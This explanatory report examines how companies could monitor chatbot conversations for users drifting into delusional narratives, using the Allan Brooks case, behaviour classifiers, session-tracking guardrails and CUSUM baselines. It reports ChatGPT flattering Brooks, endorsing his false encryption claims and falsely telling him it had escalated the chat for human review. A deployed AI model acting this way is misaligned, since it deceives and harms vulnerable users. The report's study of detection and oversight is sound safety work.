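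People may worry less about who is reading in a private chat, so what they tell a chatbot could be closer to what they intend. Forum studies can't test this. Joint narratives can also cause harms other than violence. The bookkeeper, for example, withdraws from her sister and her job without threatening anyone.

The damage radicalization does to relationships mostly happens offline. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) therefore uses posts from a subreddit where people describe relatives and friends who adopted QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, or similar beliefs. Using a language model, the researchers derived six typical courses of radicalization from these accounts and found that these courses predicted which emotional harms the narrators suffered. The accounts are one-sided, and people wrote them after the relationship had gone wrong. But they record changes at home that believers' own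 posts would probably leave out.

### When the other party is a chatbot

Several of the forum measures depend on a community. Joining r/conspiracy gives researchers a rough date and label, but no comparable event marks the start of a story between one user and a chatbot. There is also no shared vocabulary to compare the user's language with, because each user and chatbot invent their own names and phrases. Outside researchers usually can't see the chat logs either.

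The share of activity is easier to carry over to chatbots, since a monitor could count how many of a user's sessions deal with the story. Three of the bookkeeper's first five sessions are about the odd digits or tampering, compared with four of her last five. A difference of one session would mean nothing in most people's histories. This measure would be more useful for heavy users, who have several sessions a day.

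Habib and colleagues compared manosphere members who had received an above-median vote on at least one post with similar members who had not. The approved members afterwards mentioned feminism and related topics 137% more often, and their posts were toxic 25% more often. Approval may not have caused these differences, since the most committed members may write the most popular posts. If it did, chatbots are a worry, because forum users have to compete for votes, whereas most chatbot messages in Moore and colleagues' logs expressed approval.

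Experiments on such two-party exchanges have so far used simulated people. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a person while another tried to make that person's beliefs more extreme. The simulated people were more susceptible when the other model reinforced a belief they already held than when it promoted one they considered unimportant. Whether flattery, unverified claims or another tactic worked best depended on how the researchers measured extremity, so a monitor's results could also depend on the measure it uses.

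The great advantage of chat records over forum records is that they contain both sides of the exchange. A monitor can measure the chatbot's language in the same way as the user's and check which of them introduced an idea. Forum researchers can't see what people read, so Klein and colleagues could not tell whether someone had been reading r/conspiracy for years before posting there. In the bookkeeper's fourth session, the first mention of deliberate tampering is in the chatbot's list of possible explanations. A forum record might show only that she had started to write about tampering.

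## Classifiers that judge one reply or one session

A monitor can check a chatbot's messages without tracking the user over time. That might have been enough to show that something was wrong in the case of Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran some of the company's own classifiers on a sample of Brooks's chats, and they flagged most of the chatbot's messages in it.

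### The Brooks transcripts

Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, had used chatbots for about two years for recipes, emails and advice during his divorce. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his son, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a syndicated *New York Times* investigation, the chat moved on to physics, and ChatGPT called one of his remarks "incredibly insightful". Eight hours after asking about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and it replied that he was "not even remotely crazy".

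Within days he and ChatGPT had developed a theory of numbers that change over time. ChatGPT claimed to have used the theory to break standard encryption and urged him to warn people, so he contacted the US National Security Agency and other bodies. Over 21 days he spent about 300 hours in the chats, wrote 90,000 words and received more than a million. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. He stopped believing the theory when he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero.

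Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He used classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had built to study users' emotional well-being and had released publicly in March 2025, two months before the spiral. Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

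These figures show that the classifiers respond to a spiral, but not that they can distinguish one from an ordinary chat with a flattering chatbot. Moore and colleagues found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages in their 19 logs, but they had no ordinary users for comparison either. A monitor's false alarm rate depends heavily on how often the classifier flags replies in ordinary chats. Suppose a monitor raises an alert when a classifier flags at least 15 of the 20 replies in a session, and each reply is flagged independently of the others. If the classifier flags 85% of replies in spirals and 40% in ordinary chats, the monitor catches 93% of spiral sessions and raises an alert in about 0.2% of ordinary ones. If the chatbot flatters everybody and the ordinary rate is 70%, the monitor raises an alert in 42% of ordinary sessions.

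The sample also doesn't show how early the signal appeared. The dated messages in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), part of Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI, give better evidence on timing. On 13 May, a week after the question about pi, Brooks asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in some kind of role-play. It replied that it was not, that he was not hallucinating, and that he had cracked 1024-bit keys. On 19 May he wrote that his brother thought he was manic. ChatGPT answered that he was neither manic nor delusional and that most people were not ready for what he had seen. His lawyers picked these messages to make a case, but a reader who knew nothing else about Brooks would find either exchange alarming.

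The harm developed over three weeks, but signs of it were visible within the first. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the problem, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". According to Zeff, the company had not committed to using these classifiers, and it's unknown whether it was running any safety classifiers on Brooks's chats at the time. It is therefore unclear whether anyone at OpenAI saw a warning, let alone ignored it.

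OpenAI did receive a warning from Brooks himself after the spiral ended. ChatGPT told him that it had escalated the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. When he wrote to the support team, a reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. A better classifier would not have helped with either failure. In another lawsuit, a woman alleges that OpenAI had even clearer warning about her stalker. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her allegations that the company flagged the man for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and deactivated his account, and that a human team reviewed the account the next day. OpenAI allegedly warned none of the people named in his chats.

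How much of Brooks's spiral a session-level classifier could have examined depends on how many threads the spiral spanned, and published accounts differ. Nolan describes one conversation of more than a million words. The method note in the *Times* investigation refers to "conversations" from 6 May onwards. The complaint alleges that Brooks made some of his attempts to report ChatGPT in "another conversation", and that the chatbot drew on memories from earlier chats. Brooks very probably used more than one thread, though most of the spiral may have been in a single long one. This makes little difference to Adler's test, because his results count individual messages.

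The journalists also gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the middle of the story and asked for the next reply. Both models encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had, although Gemini had dismissed the theory when he presented it in a fresh chat. The test was small, but it suggests that a model judges a story less well when it is helping to write it, which is a reason to use a separate classifier.

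### Scoring the chatbot instead of the user

Adler's classifiers flagged the chatbot's behaviour, such as agreeing, rather than Brooks's state of mind. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue that a company can't measure psychological harm directly, because harm may take many sessions to develop and depends on circumstances that the chat doesn't reveal. They therefore propose counting specific chatbot behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, and they chose eight that a reader can recognise in a single reply.

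| Behaviour | Example of what counts |
|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | The chatbot says it wants to go on existing |
| Claiming human experience | It recalls a childhood or a sister |
| Claiming a body | It says it is sitting next to the user |
| Claiming emotions | It says it misses the user, though "happy to help" doesn't count |
| Reinforcing attachment | It asks the user to stay because it would be lonely |
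| Encouraging the replacement of people | It presents itself as better than human company |
| Promising unconditional agreement | It promises to back the user whatever the evidence |
| Encouraging privacy violations | It helps the user monitor someone secretly |

Labelled real examples are scarce, so the researchers produced their own. For each behaviour, software wrote 700 single prompts and 300 longer scenarios designed to provoke it, and current models answered them, producing 47,062 usable replies. A language model then judged each reply three times for each of the eight behaviours, and the majority verdict became the label. Only 2.7% of the labels were positive. One person checked 2,959 labels and agreed with 92.4% of them.

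The researchers compared four kinds of detector. A linear classifier and a small neural network both work from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a reply, and need little compute. A language-model judge works from the reply's text and needs much more compute. The fourth detector, a cascade, combines the linear classifier and the judge.

1. The linear classifier scores every reply for every behaviour, with a threshold low enough to let through at least 90% of true cases in the data used to set it.
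2. The judge reads only the replies that pass.
3. The cascade flags a behaviour only if both of them find it.

In the table, precision is the share of flags that are correct, recall is the share of true cases that the detector finds, and F1 combines the two. These figures are averages over the eight behaviours in a test set that a person labelled. The last column gives precision on 177 chatbot replies from *DelusionEval* and the related work by Moore and colleagues.

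| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision on replies from delusional chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 65.6% |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 67.9% |
| Language-model judge | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 88.4% |
| Cascade | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 96.6% |

The cascade's main advantage is its lower cost. Akpinar and colleagues also ran the detectors on 10,066 replies from WildChat, a large collection of everyday conversations with older ChatGPT models. Testing every reply for all eight behaviours would take about 80,500 checks. The linear classifier ruled out 97.1% of them, which left about 2,300 for the judge. A company with hundreds of millions of users could hardly run a judge for every check, but it might afford to run one for 3% of them.

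The cascade's performance on everyday traffic is less certain. The test set has a far higher share of positive cases than ordinary chats do, and precision usually falls as true cases become rarer. Nobody labelled the WildChat replies exhaustively, so recall there is unknown. The reported flag rates also look wrong. The paper gives 1.5% of replies for the cascade and 0.4% for the judge alone, but the cascade can flag only what the judge also flags, so its rate should be lower. The paper may have swapped the two figures.

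Role-play also caused problems. In chats that users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit, the judge flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming to have a body. Most of the flagged replies contained stage directions between asterisks, as in interactive fiction. The researchers had left role-play out of their training data, and the cascade's precision was about 76% in a sample of flags from these chats. The text alone may not show whether the user believes such claims, as with the novelist whose machine declares that it is alive.

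### The case for leaving the user out

The strongest practical reason to score the chatbot rather than the user is that the company controls the chatbot. If a new version starts telling people that it misses them, the company can retrain it, whereas deciding what to do about a user found to be fragile is much harder. Labelling is also easier, since two readers can usually agree on whether the chatbot claims to have a body, and the company doesn't have to classify anyone's mental health.

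Moore and colleagues found that claims of sentience and expressions of romantic interest were associated with longer conversations, which supports the choice of some of these behaviours. The project's Stanford website suggests using its codes to flag long runs of such messages. But nobody has shown that any of the eight behaviours predicts harm to users, and Akpinar and colleagues say that testing this needs a separate study that follows people over time.

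A more serious objection is that a chatbot can reinforce a false belief without doing any of the eight things. In the bookkeeper's ten sessions, the chatbot makes a table and a timeline, but it never claims feelings, asks her to stay or promises to agree with her. The list also misses ChatGPT's constant agreement with Brooks, because it includes promises to agree but not agreement itself, flattery or support for a false claim. The omission is understandable, because the researchers wanted behaviours that a reader can identify from one reply, and a reader can't recognise support for a false claim without knowing that the claim is false. Adler's classifiers avoid this problem by measuring agreement whether or not the user is right, but they therefore also flag a chatbot that agrees with something true.

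Leaving out the user's messages also protects privacy less than it seems to, because chatbots repeat what people tell them. On 24 May, after Brooks had stopped believing in the theory, a reply from ChatGPT mentioned his skipped meals, his sleep and his calls to national security agencies. Anyone who read only that reply would learn most of what had happened to him.

Akpinar and colleagues state that flags are not evidence of harm to an individual and that nobody should use them to judge particular users or conversations. Their system can therefore monitor a product but not identify people in trouble. Such monitoring could still have been useful in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. If OpenAI had tracked the average rate of unwavering agreement each week, the update should have shown up as a jump.

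### Flags that come in clusters

One flagged reply means little, so Akpinar and colleagues looked at how flags were distributed within conversations. They ran the cascade on 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations in *DelusionEval* and found at least one of the eight behaviours in 14.9% of replies. They then divided how often a behaviour occurs in the reply after a flagged one by how often it occurs overall. This ratio, called "lift", was about 3.6 for claims of emotion and 7.3 for reinforcing attachment. Different behaviours also tended to appear in the same reply.

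These clusters could come from escalation, with one claim of feeling leading to the next, or from some conversations having a higher rate throughout. Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's delusional messages predict more of the same suggests escalation. To see how the second explanation could work, suppose a chatbot claims emotions in 20% of its replies in a quarter of conversations and never in the others. The overall rate is 5%, while the rate just after a flagged reply is 20%, which gives a lift of 4 even if the flags within each conversation fall at random. Conversations could differ in this way because some users ask for a more emotional companion.

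The explanation may not matter much for monitoring, because a conversation with eight flags in twenty replies stands out either way, but it matters for deciding what to do. If each claim makes the next more likely, stopping the first could prevent the rest. If the user asked for that style, the chatbot will probably return to it.

### Detectors that track a whole session

Counting flags treats a session as a pile of separate replies. Other detectors use their order. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, study what they call conversational risk accumulation, where harm arises from a series of turns that each look acceptable. A turn here is a user's message together with the reply. Their definition uses two scores. The score *g* judges a turn on its own, while *G* judges it in the light of the turns before it. A session shows accumulation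 if

- the session as a whole is harmful,
- *g* stays below its threshold at every turn, and
- *G* reaches its own threshold at one turn or more.

Under this definition, whether harm counts as gradual depends partly on the classifier behind *g*. Brooks's spiral would probably count if *g* measured self-harm, because he wrote mostly about mathematics. It would not count if *g* measured unwavering agreement and flagged a reply from the first evening.

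Mishra and colleagues build *G* from three signals. The first measures how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose by comparing embeddings of the user's first stated aim and a summary of the current state. The second adds up the sensitive details revealed so far. The third tracks whether the chatbot refuses less often than earlier in the session.

These signals are meant mainly for detecting people who try to get prohibited help in small steps, and they suit ordinary drift less well. If the bookkeeper had held all her conversations in one thread, the first signal would have jumped when she asked about sleep, which was harmless, and again at the message to her sister. It would have moved much less between rounding and tampering, where the real change took place. The signal for refusals would have stayed flat, since the chatbot never refused. Only the count of sensitive details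 might have risen at the right time, when she added dates from her own life.

Even on the problem they were meant for, the signals were weak when the researchers combined them in a weighted sum, which reached an AUROC of about 0.60. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful session higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. A neural network that learned from the course of each session reached 0.919 on conversations written by people, but Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier that read the full transcripts, reached 0.997 on the same test. For short conversations, a company may need only an ordinary classifier that reads the whole text.

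That test contained 972 sessions of three user turns each. The harmful ones came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, so a detector could also score well by recognising differences in style.

### When length gives the answer away

Mishra and colleagues found a simpler flaw in CoSafe, an older dataset of 1,800 sessions. Every harmful session in it has three user turns and every harmless session has one, so a program that only counts turns separates them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. A detector that is trained on this data and scores well may have learned only to count turns. To avoid this, Mishra and colleagues wrote their own test sessions in pairs, one harmful and one harmless, on the same topic and each eight turns long.

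Research on drift is especially prone to this mistake because the known cases come from extremely heavy users. Brooks, for example, had more than 5,000 exchanges with ChatGPT in three weeks. A detector trained on chats like his and a random sample of ordinary ones could learn to treat length as a sign of harm. It would then flag programmers and novelists for their long chats, and miss anyone who drifted in short sessions like the bookkeeper's.

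Length may still be a real warning sign, since safeguards weaken in long conversations and someone who talks to a chatbot for 14 hours a day probably isn't sleeping enough. A fair test would report how much a detector improves on a simple message count. Akpinar and colleagues' clustering result is less affected by length because it compares replies with one another, but it includes no ordinary long conversations to show what normal clustering looks like.

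### Tracking the emotional direction

*Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) presents GAUGE, a method that considers both what a chatbot wrote and what it might have written. The method was developed with children in mind. The paper discusses the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after a companion chatbot had answered his hints with affection. A filter for toxic language would not have flagged the chatbot's replies, because they contained no hate speech or instructions for self-harm.

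A language model writes by giving every possible next piece of text a probability and then choosing one. At each step, GAUGE reads off the probabilities of words on a fixed list of emotional terms, including words that the model doesn't choose. It averages their logarithms over the reply, which yields a list of numbers, **z**. Beforehand, the researchers had run the same procedure on dialogues that people had labelled safe or harmful. Each harmful dialogue pulled a reference list, **λ**, towards its own numbers, and each safe one pushed it away. The main score for a new reply is the cosine of the angle between the two lists,

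cos(**λ**, **z**),

which is close to 1 when the reply leans the same way as the harmful examples. This adds only 2–3% to the running time, because the model has to compute the probabilities anyway.

On the parts of a public dataset that deal with emotional and mental health risks, GAUGE reached an AUROC of 0.67. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, scored 0.59, and two classifiers for hateful or toxic language scored 0.51 and 0.34. A score of 0.34 is worse than guessing, and means that the classifier tended to rate harmful dialogues as less toxic than safe ones. Even GAUGE scores a harmless dialogue as riskier than a harmful one in about a third of such pairs.

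Park and colleagues also report that GAUGE missed 6% of 299 requests unsuitable for children, while Llama Guard 3 missed 97%. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the model was supposed to refuse all of those requests, so a detector that flagged everything would have missed none.

GAUGE can also rate a sympathetic reply as harmful. Park and colleagues point out that a reply acknowledging why someone feels hopeless uses dark words for a good reason. With grandiose stories, the opposite error seems likely. ChatGPT's messages to Brooks were full of excitement, and a score derived from gloomy or hostile dialogues might well rate them as healthy. Although Park and colleagues describe their subject as escalation, the score covers one reply at a time, so a monitor would have to store and compare scores to detect a trend. Outsiders often can't use the method because it requires the model's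 internal probabilities.

### Identical sessions, different pasts

Better training can fix many of these errors, but even a perfect session-level classifier could not distinguish identical sessions that arise from different circumstances. In her ninth session, the bookkeeper asks for help writing a kind message telling her sister she needs some distance. Suppose another woman, whose sister has borrowed money from her for years and has started to shout at her children, types the same words in a new chat. The chatbot gives both women the same draft, and both thank it and leave.

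For one of them the message is a sensible step, while for the other it removes one of the last people who might have questioned her story. But a session-level classifier receives the same text twice, so it must give the same score twice. The most accurate score it can give is an average over everyone who might have produced that text:

best score = sum over all pasts of (probability of that past, given the session) × (probability of harm, given that past and the session).

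If one in a thousand people who ask for such a message are withdrawing into a harmful narrative, the most accurate possible score for both women is 0.001. Any threshold flags either all thousand people or none of them. More training data would only make the estimate of 0.001 more precise.

In practice, users often describe earlier events during a session. Brooks told ChatGPT about his obsession and his brother's worries, and those messages alone would have given a classifier a good deal of information about the preceding weeks. If the bookkeeper had explained why she wanted distance from her sister, her session would no longer have matched the other woman's. A monitor could also read the notes that the chatbot's memory supplies, but then it would be using information from earlier sessions.

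## Monitoring that follows a user across sessions

A monitor could tell the two women apart if it kept a record of their earlier sessions. The company could store the conversations, written notes about them, a score for each session, or one running total per user. Smaller records are cheaper to store and reveal less about the user, but the company can learn less from them later.

### What a monitor can carry forward

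| Record | What it can help detect | What it loses | What it would hold on the bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Who first raised an idea, how the wording hardened, and things nobody thought to look for at the time | Nothing until the company deletes them, though rereading them is expensive | All ten sessions |
| Written notes | Connections between facts from different sessions | Whatever the note's writer thought unimportant | Perhaps "investigating tampering at work", without the rounding |
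| Session scores | Rises, falls and jumps in whatever the classifier measures | The reason for each score | Seven scores below 0.1, then 0.35, 0.05 and 0.4 |
| Running total | A lasting rise | The order and dates of the sessions | One number |

Only transcripts let a company answer a question it hadn't thought of earlier. If a reviewer in week eleven wants to know who first mentioned tampering, the transcript of the fourth session shows that the chatbot did. A note would help only if its writer had recorded this, and scores wouldn't help. But companies don't keep every transcript. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

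A language model may also struggle to use a complete record. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had three models track things like warehouse stock through 100-turn conversations, with a question at every turn. When the models received the whole conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after the twentieth. When they received only a short summary of the current state, accuracy stayed between 65% and 71% over the last 80 turns.

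The experiment probably overstates the advantage of notes. A program wrote the summaries without errors, but a language model would make some. The long conversations also contained the models' own earlier mistakes, whereas a monitor would read a conversation it took no part in. All three models are weaker than current ones.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short, factual notes about earlier signs of risk. A model OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. The company keeps the notes for a limited time but doesn't say how long. Mental health experts advised on when to create one, how much earlier context matters and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

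The notes are separate from ChatGPT's memory feature and are meant to make its replies more careful. ChatGPT might try to calm the user, withhold details or suggest something safer. OpenAI tested this on simulated high-risk conversations, measuring how often the model gave the intended safe reply.

| Improvement in safe replies | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |
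| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |

Safety summaries can explain only the gains across conversations, so the gains within one conversation presumably come from the accompanying training, which taught ChatGPT to take earlier messages into account.

The percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the rates before the change. If they are relative increases in the share of safe replies, a gain of 52% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 91%. The starting rate can't have been above 66%, because the result would exceed 100%. If they are percentage points, the starting rate can't have been above 48%. Either way, ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of the tests on harm to others across conversations. These were internal tests of deliberately difficult cases, so they don't show how often it failed real users.

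The figures also aren't comparable with those in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reported a 65–80% reduction in replies that fell short of what the company wanted.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. But if the evaluators gave whole marks from 1 to 5, they must have given less than 5 for accuracy in between a sixth and two thirds of the evaluations. An error in a note can affect several later conversations, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any way for the user to correct it. In everyday chats, the company found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

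Safety summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusional narratives. OpenAI mentions only biology and cyber safety as possible additions. The bookkeeper threatens nobody, so her chats would not trigger a safety summary.

A wider scope might not catch her either, because the system has to detect something worth recording, and her first seven sessions contain very little of that. Notes are most useful when someone reveals a danger once and later asks a related question that looks innocent. Slow drift may never include such a disclosure.

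### Other uses of earlier sessions

OpenAI's measures against violence also take a user's history into account. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems examine what people write and how they behave. When the systems flag an account or a conversation, trained reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and any relevant patterns over time. This context helps reviewers understand a flag, but it can't help with users the systems never flag.

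According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that the company may pause the account for a time after several such chats. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), which summarises the same announcement, when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will also be more cautious about sharing information that could be misused.

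Counting ended chats can identify a user who keeps returning to an obvious danger. But each session adds either one or nothing to the count, so if ten sessions each fall just short of the threshold, the count stays at zero.

For business customers, companies have developed cross-session monitoring to detect deliberate misuse. As of August 2026, Anthropic required 30 days of data storage for customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that Anthropic considered this storage essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

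OpenAI proposed to carry much less information forward. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for risk across related interactions, whereas the company's earlier safety systems for customers with no data retention judged each interaction alone. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains that OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal. A similar signal could in principle help monitor drift, but someone would first have to define what it should indicate. That is easier for a computer attack, whose steps security experts know in advance, than for a story that a user and a chatbot invent together.

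### Adding up small changes

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard method for detecting a lasting change in a series of numbers. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. For each new session, the monitor calculates

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k),

and raises an alarm when S_t ≥ h. Here x_t is the score of session t, and S_t is the running total after it, which starts at zero. The allowance k is subtracted from every score, so only sessions that score above k increase the total. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up credit that would hide a later change. This also solves the problem with simply adding up the scores, where a hundred ordinary sessions could outweigh a few alarming ones.

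Suppose a user's sessions usually score 0.1 and rise to 0.4 after the user drifts. The operator sets k at 0.25, halfway between the two, and h at 1.5. Before the change, the total stays at zero. Afterwards, each session adds 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, so the total reaches 1.5 and triggers the alarm at the tenth drifted session. A monitor that flags only sessions scoring above 0.8 would never flag this user.

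| Score of every session after the change | CUSUM alarm | Alarm from the 0.8 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Never | Never |
| 0.3 | 30th session | Never |
| 0.4 | 10th session | Never |
| 0.6 | 5th session | Never |
| 0.9 | 3rd session | 1st session |

The monitor never detects a drift to 0.2, even though the score has doubled, because each session is still 0.05 below the allowance. Lowering the allowance, k, to 0.15 would catch the drift at the 30th session. But an ordinary user's score would then be only 0.05 below the allowance, so the running total would take longer to fall after a chance high score. The running total is also slower to react to an obvious danger, as the last row of the table shows, which is a reason to keep the single-session threshold as well.

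Real scores are unlikely to jump once and then stay constant. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tracked concerning chatbot behaviour in simulated conversations and found four typical patterns: low risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation that persisted, and escalation followed by recovery. The behaviour escalated more steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis than with those who had depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment.

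Those patterns describe turns within a conversation, but a user's sessions could follow similar ones. If the scores start from 0.1 and rise by 0.03 per session, the CUSUM alarm goes off at the 15th session, when the score is 0.55, but the score doesn't cross the 0.8 threshold until the 24th. If a user scores 0.4 for six sessions and then recovers, the CUSUM total climbs to 0.9 and returns to zero six sessions later without triggering an alarm.

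Everyday use can prevent this method from detecting a story. If someone discusses the story in every second session, scoring 0.4, and asks about recipes in the others, scoring 0.1, the total returns to zero after each recipe session. If two sessions out of three concern the story, the alarm comes at the 26th session instead of the tenth. The monitor could keep a separate total for each subject, but it would have to identify which sessions belong together.

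The bookkeeper would not trigger the alarm. Her total would be 0.1 after the eighth session, zero after the ninth and 0.15 after the tenth. It would take nine more sessions like the tenth to reach 1.5, or about ten weeks at her usual pace. Adding up scores doesn't help much when the classifier gives the sessions such low scores.

The number of sessions is also a poor measure of time. A user who opens ten chats a day could trigger an alarm in one day that the bookkeeper would take months to trigger. A single score per day would reduce this difference but delay alarms for very heavy users. Allan Brooks spent about 14 hours a day with ChatGPT, and at 0.4 a day his alarm would have come on the tenth day, when the spiral was already well under way.

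Some classifiers from earlier research could supply the scores. For example, Akpinar and colleagues designed their flags for chatbot replies to be combined over time, though not to judge individual users.

### What counts as usual

The example assumes that the monitor knows the user's ordinary score. For this baseline, it could use the average for all users, the average of the user's early sessions, or a rolling average of their most recent sessions, and the choice can change who gets flagged.

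The table applies the same CUSUM rule to three invented users, with k always set 0.15 above the baseline. The average user scores 0.1. One of the three is a novelist who writes about a conscious machine and has scored 0.4 since her first session. The other two start at 0.1, then one jumps to 0.4 and the other rises by 0.01 per session.

| Baseline | Novelist, always 0.4 | Jump from 0.1 to 0.4 | Slow rise from 0.1 |
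|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all users | Alarm at 10th session | Alarm at 10th session | Alarm at 32nd session |
| User's own early sessions | No alarm | Alarm at 10th session | Alarm at 32nd session |
| User's last 20 sessions | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

A population baseline flags the novelist just because her use is unusual. A rolling baseline doesn't flag her, but it misses slow drift because it rises with the score. When the score climbs slowly from 0.1 to 0.7 over 60 sessions, it ends only about 0.1 above the average of the previous 20 sessions. Even after the sudden jump, the baseline catches up with the score before the total reaches the alarm level, and the total peaks at about 0.83.

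The user's own early sessions are the best baseline in the table, but only because those sessions were normal. Three of the bookkeeper's first five sessions already concern the odd digits or tampering. Someone who brings a summary from another company's chatbot may already be partway through a narrative in their first session. Brooks, by contrast, had used chatbots for ordinary purposes for about two years, so a company with access to those chats would have had a much better baseline.

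Şenol ran into the problem of a contaminated baseline when testing CUSUM and four other detectors. Some conversations were meant to show normal performance because their questions never became harder. But the models' accuracy collapsed in these too, within the first 20 turns, before any detector could form a baseline. With most settings, no accuracy threshold kept false alarms to the 5% target.

An early baseline also becomes outdated. If the novelist had begun her book in her second year with the chatbot, her scores would have jumped for a harmless reason, and the monitor would have kept raising alarms until someone reset the baseline.

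A compromise is to start from the population average and give the user's own record more weight as it grows. After n sessions, the baseline could be

(n × the user's average + 10 × the population average) / (n + 10).

For the novelist, this gives 0.325 after 30 sessions, and she never triggers an alarm. A new user who is already deep in a delusion and scores 0.4 from the start doesn't trigger one either. Without further information, the monitor can't distinguish the two users.

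A user's scores can also change because the chatbot has changed. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) tracked chatbot behaviour by user and week for four weeks, using a statistical model that allowed each user a different starting level. The mix of vulnerable states among users did not shift detectably, but the chatbot's behaviour did, with what the study calls "corrective friction" rising from 2.9% to 6.0%. A monitor that scored only whole sessions could mistake such a change for a change in the user.

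One way to avoid this is to subtract the average change across all users in the same week from each user's score. But when an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic in April 2025, this correction would have hidden part of the danger in every user's score, so a company would also need to monitor the average.

### How much one person's record can reveal

Real scores also vary by chance, which makes small changes hard to detect. Şenol calculated the limit for a simple case, in which each answer is either right or wrong and a detector looks once at the average of n answers. To detect a fall in accuracy 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%, the fall must be at least about

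(1.64 σ₀ + 0.84 σ₁) / √n,

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer before and after the change. With 20 answers and a starting accuracy of 80%, the smallest detectable fall is 24 percentage points. A monitor that checks again after every turn has more chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a stricter threshold. With 67 checks, the limit rises to 38 points.

In simulations of the detectors, the smallest fall they could reliably detect from a single 100-turn conversation was about 50 points. Combining six conversations reduced this to 20 points, and combining 18 reduced it to 10. These figures don't transfer directly to scores for delusional belief, but the square root in the formula applies much more widely, so halving the smallest detectable change takes about four times as much data.

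Combining scores across users would help a company notice that a new model had become more sycophantic, but not find one drifting user among thousands whose scores haven't changed. To get more data on one user, a monitor has to either analyze each session more closely or wait for more sessions, and the user's belief may harden in the meantime.

### Hours, nights and narrowing topics

Monitoring could also use signals other than the content of chats, such as time spent using the chatbot, which OpenAI already uses in one product. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) describes reminders to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours. The rule can be crude because a mistaken reminder does almost no harm.

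Brooks's case and the study by Fang and colleagues give some support for treating long hours of chatbot use as a sign of drift, but neither shows how well long hours predict delusional belief. An increase over the user's own past use would probably be more informative than the number of hours, though it has the same baseline problems as any other score.

Chatting at night could be a sign of lost sleep. The man in *Lost in Delusion* and the user in OpenAI's example who thought he was invincible both barely slept. These cases don't show how many people who chat at night are well, such as nurses on late shifts and parents of newborns. The longest break from chatting in each 24 hours may be a better measure than the time of day, because a nurse who sleeps until the afternoon would still have a long break. A break doesn't prove that someone slept, but someone who goes several days without a long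 one probably isn't sleeping enough.

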